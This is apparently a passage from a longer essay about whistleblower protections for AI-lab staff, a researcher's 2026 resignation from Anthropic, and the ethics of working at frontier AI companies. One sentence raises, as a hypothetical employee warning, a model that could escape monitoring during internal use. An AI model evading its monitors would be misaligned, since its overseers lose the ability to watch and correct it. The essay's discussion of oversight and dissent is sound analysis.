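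In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but warned that employees might still fear that it would dismiss them or sue them for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

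On 4 June, Hilton and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

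- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, a position close to De George's. Most companies would not willingly grant their last request, since the employee would often have to judge for herself that the other processes had failed.

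In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's staff agreements could penalise people for reporting to federal regulators. Senator Charles Grassley then asked Altman for proof that this had changed. OpenAI replied that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms in May and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI published that policy in October.

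In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic was removing them and that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns. From late 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to giving staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic later published its whistleblowing policy.

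These policies are much better than the exit agreements. They give employees a way to raise concerns inside the company and confirm that they can go to the government. But the letter's signatories most wanted an independent organisation that could understand the technical evidence, and the policies don't provide one. METR could be such an organisation, but OpenAI dismissed Korbak in 2026, and he says the reason was how he spoke to METR.

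### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect only certain people who report certain information to certain recipients. A report that falls outside any one of these limits may be unprotected, however important it is. The main rules for AI staff in California and the European Union, and the bill before Congress, differ on all three limits.

| | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
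| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and some colleagues who can investigate |
| California's general law | All employees | A breach of a law or regulation | Government bodies, superiors, and colleagues who can investigate |
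| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, superiors, and colleagues who can investigate |
| EU rules | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

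All three researchers probably count as covered employees under SB 53, because they tested models for misalignment, worked on safety cases or investigated the Hugging Face attack. The law protects what they told their superiors if they had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a specific and substantial danger. A general worry that models were becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough. A warning that a particular model could escape monitoring while OpenAI was using it internally would be more likely to qualify. A single board member also may not count as someone with authority over an employee.

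SB 53 does not list outside evaluators, other researchers or the press among the protected recipients. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak solely for how he communicated with METR, the law probably would not help him. If he could show that his internal warnings also contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. So the outcome of a lawsuit could depend on details that OpenAI has not made public.

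A former xAI engineer is testing California's protections in a similar dispute. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the law firm BAM Law, summarises his allegation that xAI dismissed him days before he was due to present safety recommendations to its leaders. The court would have to decide whether he lost his job for raising safety concerns or for a legitimate reason such as poor performance. He also says he forfeited shares, which shows that a company can make speaking up expensive even without an exit agreement.

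Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and employers could not use confidentiality agreements to avoid it. It would also protect reports of dangers that are not yet illegal, which addresses one of the main complaints in "A Right to Warn". The provision on theft fits Aschenbrenner's memo almost exactly, and would probably have protected him if the memo was the reason for his dismissal. The bill would do less for Korbak, because METR is not on its list of recipients for protected disclosures.

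The EU's rules are the most generous. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, including very likely future ones. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it. She may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But the directive protects only reports of actual or likely breaches of the law, and choosing a less transparent architecture may not be a breach. The rules also probably would not apply when an American company dismisses staff outside the EU.

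OpenAI's remaining employees have a protected way to report concerns outside the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. An employee covered by SB 53 can give that office evidence of a serious danger, and her confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop her. Federal law also shields her from liability for giving a trade secret to an official in confidence, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She doesn't have to go through every internal procedure first, although De George would want her to.

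That route is designed for evidence of danger or lawbreaking. A researcher who only suspects a problem may first need to ask an outside expert whether she has understood it, and none of these laws clearly protects that conversation. California could add approved evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. OpenAI could do much the same without a new law by telling its staff in writing which information they may show METR, about which systems, and who can approve exceptions.

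## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the choice to stay or leave

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, chose to leave his job, unlike the three OpenAI safety researchers who lost theirs. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who believes that has to ask whether to do the job at all, as well as how to do it properly.

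### What he said and who agreed

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

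Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors but expected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he had moved there because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, he was fairly hopeful about an agreement among American developers because the attack on Hugging Face had made one easier to reach.

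Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

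### What his resignation changed

The Associated Press (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and other chief executives agreed with him. Much of the push to slow down had begun before Coxon resigned, so he can't be credited with all of it. More than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Two days before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's chief scientist had written in favour of voluntary steps to slow down.

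Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused OpenAI to postpone its stock market listing or only prompted it to announce a delay it had already planned. The second is more likely, because Nolan reported the day after Coxon's posts that the timetable had already slipped towards 2027.

Coxon has a better claim to have made a private worry public. The Irish Times reports that one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice, and that they quickly spread his message. Critics took their help as evidence of a coordinated plot. Help with publicity doesn't affect whether his claims were true, and Hubinger and Marks had no obvious reason to invent a danger in their own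 employer's work. Their support probably did a good deal to stop people from dismissing Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

### Two earlier departures

Two researchers had left the same companies within days of each other in February 2026, for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left with plans to study poetry. In a letter to colleagues that he posted on X, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he described no specific incident.

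Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a business built on advertising would come under pressure to exploit what they had said. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she proposed other ways to pay for the service and to oversee the use of its data.

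OpenAI could have met Hitzig's objection by changing one policy. Coxon wanted an industry-wide slowdown, which no single company could bring about. In his letter, Sharma named nothing that Anthropic could have fixed, so the letter may have been an honest account of his conscience but was of little use to anyone trying to judge the company. David Robinson's later criticism of OpenAI was more like Hitzig's, since he named practices he wanted changed.

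### George the chemist

A role can't justify taking the role in the first place, as the executioner Sanson's critic pointed out.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams described the standard case in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man points out that the research will go on without him and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal. Under utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best results overall, George should accept. Williams thought George could rightly refuse. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that treating George's deepest convictions as one more item to add up is an attack on his integrity.

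George's case only partly resembles that of a worried AI engineer. The older chemist wants George for the job because he would work without enthusiasm. An engineer who joined a developer intending to work slowly would be deceiving her employer, and if she worked well, she could no longer argue that her replacement would do more harm. The argument suits a safety researcher better, because she can do her best work and still hope to do more good than the next candidate. George also needs the money badly, whereas people who can train frontier models usually have other well-paid options.

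### Whether a replacement makes leaving pointless

People who stay often argue that someone else would do the same work if they left. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds this argument fairly weak. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers are short of talent.

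Suppose an engineer brings a dangerous system 10 days closer each year. After she resigns, the company needs three months to hire someone 80 per cent as good. In the first year, the replacement brings the system closer by three-quarters of 8 days, or 6 days. Her departure therefore delays the system by 4 days in the first year and 2 more in each later year. If the replacement came from a rival developer, the rival has a vacancy too, and the industry loses more. The delay is small, but so is one person's contribution, so it is misleading to call the work important and the departure pointless. For a safety researcher, the same arithmetic counts against leaving, because the world would lose 4 days of protection in the first year.

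A public resignation can also inform outsiders, unlike a pretraining engineer's quiet move to a bank. Coxon's announcement probably mattered far more than the work Anthropic lost. That isn't a reason for everyone to resign in public, since the fiftieth such letter would attract less attention than the first.

Even if the replacement were identical and nobody noticed the change, the first engineer might still be responsible for what she helped build. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it anyway.

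### Degrees of complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the group project that causes it, whether or not their own part made a difference. His example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircraft attacked the city that no single crew changed the outcome. If that excused each airman, nobody would be accountable for the fire.

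Kutz's principle covers a great many people, including the company's accountants and perhaps its cooks, so it needs a way to tell them apart. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer one. In outline, their formula is:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for how freely and knowingly the person acts, B for how bad the main wrong is, C for how much she contributes to it, and S for how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Someone who embraces a bad purpose is therefore to blame even if she contributes almost nothing. The formula is a guide to which factors matter, but nobody could put exact numbers into it.

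| | Contribution to the danger | Knowledge of the danger | Shares the aim of building the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | Direct and often central | High | Usually |
| Safety researcher | Mixed, and may reduce the danger overall | Highest | Sometimes |
| Recruiter | Indirect, through the people hired | Often limited | Usually |

The capabilities engineer, who makes models more powerful, is the most complicit of the three. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data does the most to bring dangerous systems closer, and Coxon did this kind of work in pretraining.

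The safety researcher is the least complicit if her work reduces the danger, but she can't assume that it does. Training models on human ratings of their answers began as a way to make the models behave as intended, but it also made them much more useful, which probably sped up the field. If her work increases the danger, she has less excuse because she understands that danger better than almost anyone.

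The recruiter may contribute more than she seems to. If she fills 20 engineering posts a year, each a month sooner than the company otherwise would have, she adds 20 months of engineering work, which is more than one engineer does in a year. She may know much less about the danger than an engineer does, which reduces her blame until somebody explains it to her.

Under both theories, people can be complicit only in a wrong. If a careful company is justified in staying in the race, as Anthropic argues, its staff bear much less blame. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice overall. In 1994, aid agencies fed Rwandan refugees in camps controlled by men who had organised the genocide. The agencies that stayed helped those men but also kept a great many innocent people alive.

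### The case for staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument about himself when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He acknowledges in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the case against his new employer is serious. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He writes that "this is not a game humanity is ready to play." He thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world would forbid Anthropic to try.

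He joined anyway, for three main reasons. He thought he was unusually well suited to the work. He expected to learn how AI development works in practice after years of writing about it from outside. He also believed a leading developer can do things others can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm but doesn't base his decision on that, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution.

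80,000 Hours agrees that safety staff inside a company may have better models, more computing power and closer contact with decision-makers. But it advises against taking a job mainly to change the company's culture. It also tells readers to avoid most other roles, including human resources and communications, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, which is a reason to read its guide with some care.

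One reader replied that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the company, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. The second criticism is partly unfair, because Carlsmith does discuss working from outside to restrain AI development. He argues that the world also needs progress on safety, and that developers can promote restraint too. The critic is right, though, that Carlsmith says little about how much he personally could have achieved as a campaigner.

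Events since Carlsmith joined Anthropic give his argument mixed support. The company dropped its pledge to pause and drafted a bill to override state AI laws, but it also called for a joint slowdown and let in outside evaluators. Carlsmith himself had warned against relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business.

Staying can also change what a person believes. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* describes an essay by Ivan Vendrov, who left the company in 2023. He suspected that it was not doing what mattered, but he recalled thinking, "I can't win any of the arguments." His colleagues may have been right, but a person surrounded by clever people who chose to stay will also hear the case for staying far more often, and better argued, than the case for leaving.

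### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. Managers also listen more carefully to someone who might leave.

Hirschman saw that when people can easily leave an organization, dissent within it can weaken, because the people who care most tend to leave first. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR in late August, and Coxon followed within weeks, so Anthropic lost two people who might have objected to its later decisions. But people who leave a company can stay in the field, as Benton could by studying the risks of AI at METR.

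Hirschman also observed that when an organisation can do great harm to the public, its worried members cannot escape that harm by resigning, so they stay to prevent the worst. The danger that would otherwise be a reason to leave becomes a reason to stay, and staying seems more important as the danger grows. AI safety researchers closely fit this description.

Staff who stay can organise, which gives them some of the power of a threat to leave. A developer can replace one engineer in a few months, but not 200 who leave together. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a side project among AI researchers, aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reports. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and urged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

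In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong the threat to leave together is when they used it to bring back Sam Altman, against a board that was trying to supervise him. Coxon has since claimed that developers give "lip service" to slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, the threat already affects what executives say, and staff could demand something they can check, such as a published condition for stopping a training run. American labour law protects most employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect a protest that is only about danger to the public.

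### What shares do to judgment

Developers pay staff partly in shares, which employees earn by staying for a set period. Coxon left Anthropic after four months and would have earned his first shares after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

Unvested shares mainly affect when people leave. Suppose an engineer's shares vest at $100,000 a month for four years, and she is fairly sure that she ought to go. If she waits another month to be certain, she will earn $100,000 and then face the same choice again. She can spend a year this way, earning $1.2 million, without ever deciding to stay. In May 2025, Anthropic added another reason to wait by offering to buy back up to $2 million of shares per person, but only from people who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become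 millionaires this month*. Amodei has reportedly wondered whether some recent recruits came for the money, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*.

Vested shares cause a different problem. Their owner keeps them if she resigns, but until she sells them, she loses money whenever the company does something costly for safety. Anthropic's staff can now see such losses in the share price, because the company's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

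In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith would accept Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that he had never noticed his own shares affecting what he argued for. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is surely right. Carlsmith conceded that the conflict was real. He accepted the shares for the time being because he valued the donations they would allow and his own security and freedom, and he promised to keep reviewing the decision.

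He also pointed out that if only safety staff gave up their shares, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more powerful. A company could avoid this by paying its safety reviewers the same total amount, all in cash. That would be a sensible rule for anyone whose findings can delay a release, though it would not remove their fear of losing a good salary.

Promising the money to charity reduces the financial incentive less than it seems to. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, but Lake (2026) notes in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* that Clark's pledge is revocable. Even a donor with a binding pledge still wants a high share price. The Anthropic employee on LessWrong said that the company gives three shares for every one that early staff donate, up to half of their holding. If the price falls by $10, the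 chosen charity therefore loses $40 for each matched share, so an employee who donates may have more reason to protect the company's value than one who keeps her shares for herself.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, Rob Reich asked him why he had not given them up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that, after widespread ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. If anything, the shares made his warning more believable, since he stood to lose money if people acted on it, but keeping them would have meant profiting from work he had condemned.

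### When staying stops being defensible

| View | An employee should leave when |
|---|---|
| Results alone matter | Another realistic option would do more good, after counting her replacement and what her departure tells others |
| Williams on integrity | The work requires her to act against convictions at the centre of her life |
| Kutz on taking part | She believes the project is wrong and her own work is meant to make it succeed |
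| Lepora and Goodin on complicity | The good she does no longer outweighs her contribution, or she could do the same good in a cleaner job |
| Hirschman on voice | Managers have stopped responding to her objections, and staying no longer gives her any influence |

Under almost any of these views, Coxon's own beliefs obliged him to stop doing pretraining. Hindustan Times reports that he had earlier assumed governments would slow development if it became necessary. As long as that belief was reasonable, he could leave the danger to people with the authority to deal with it, as the second of the four questions requires. Once he stopped believing it, he was helping to build something that he thought might kill everyone and that he expected nobody to stop.

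It is less clear whether he should have left Anthropic altogether. A friend had once urged him to move from pretraining to safer work, and he told the Stanford audience he was not convinced that leaving had more impact than "staying and doing safety research". He said he might go back. His doubt about leaving is reasonable if only results matter. Under Kutz's view, he could return to a job meant to make the models safer, but not to his old job.

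A safety researcher can defend staying longer if she can say what would make her leave. Carlsmith named one condition, that he could no longer write in public as freely as he wanted. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but his essay does not say what should trigger that. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, gave a partial answer, speaking only for himself. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act.

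Conditions this broad are easy to reinterpret later, especially for someone whose shares are about to vest. An employee should write down in advance her own conditions that another person could check, such as a release going ahead over the safety team's written objection. She should give a copy to a friend whose income doesn't depend on the company and ask that friend to tell her when one of the conditions has been met.
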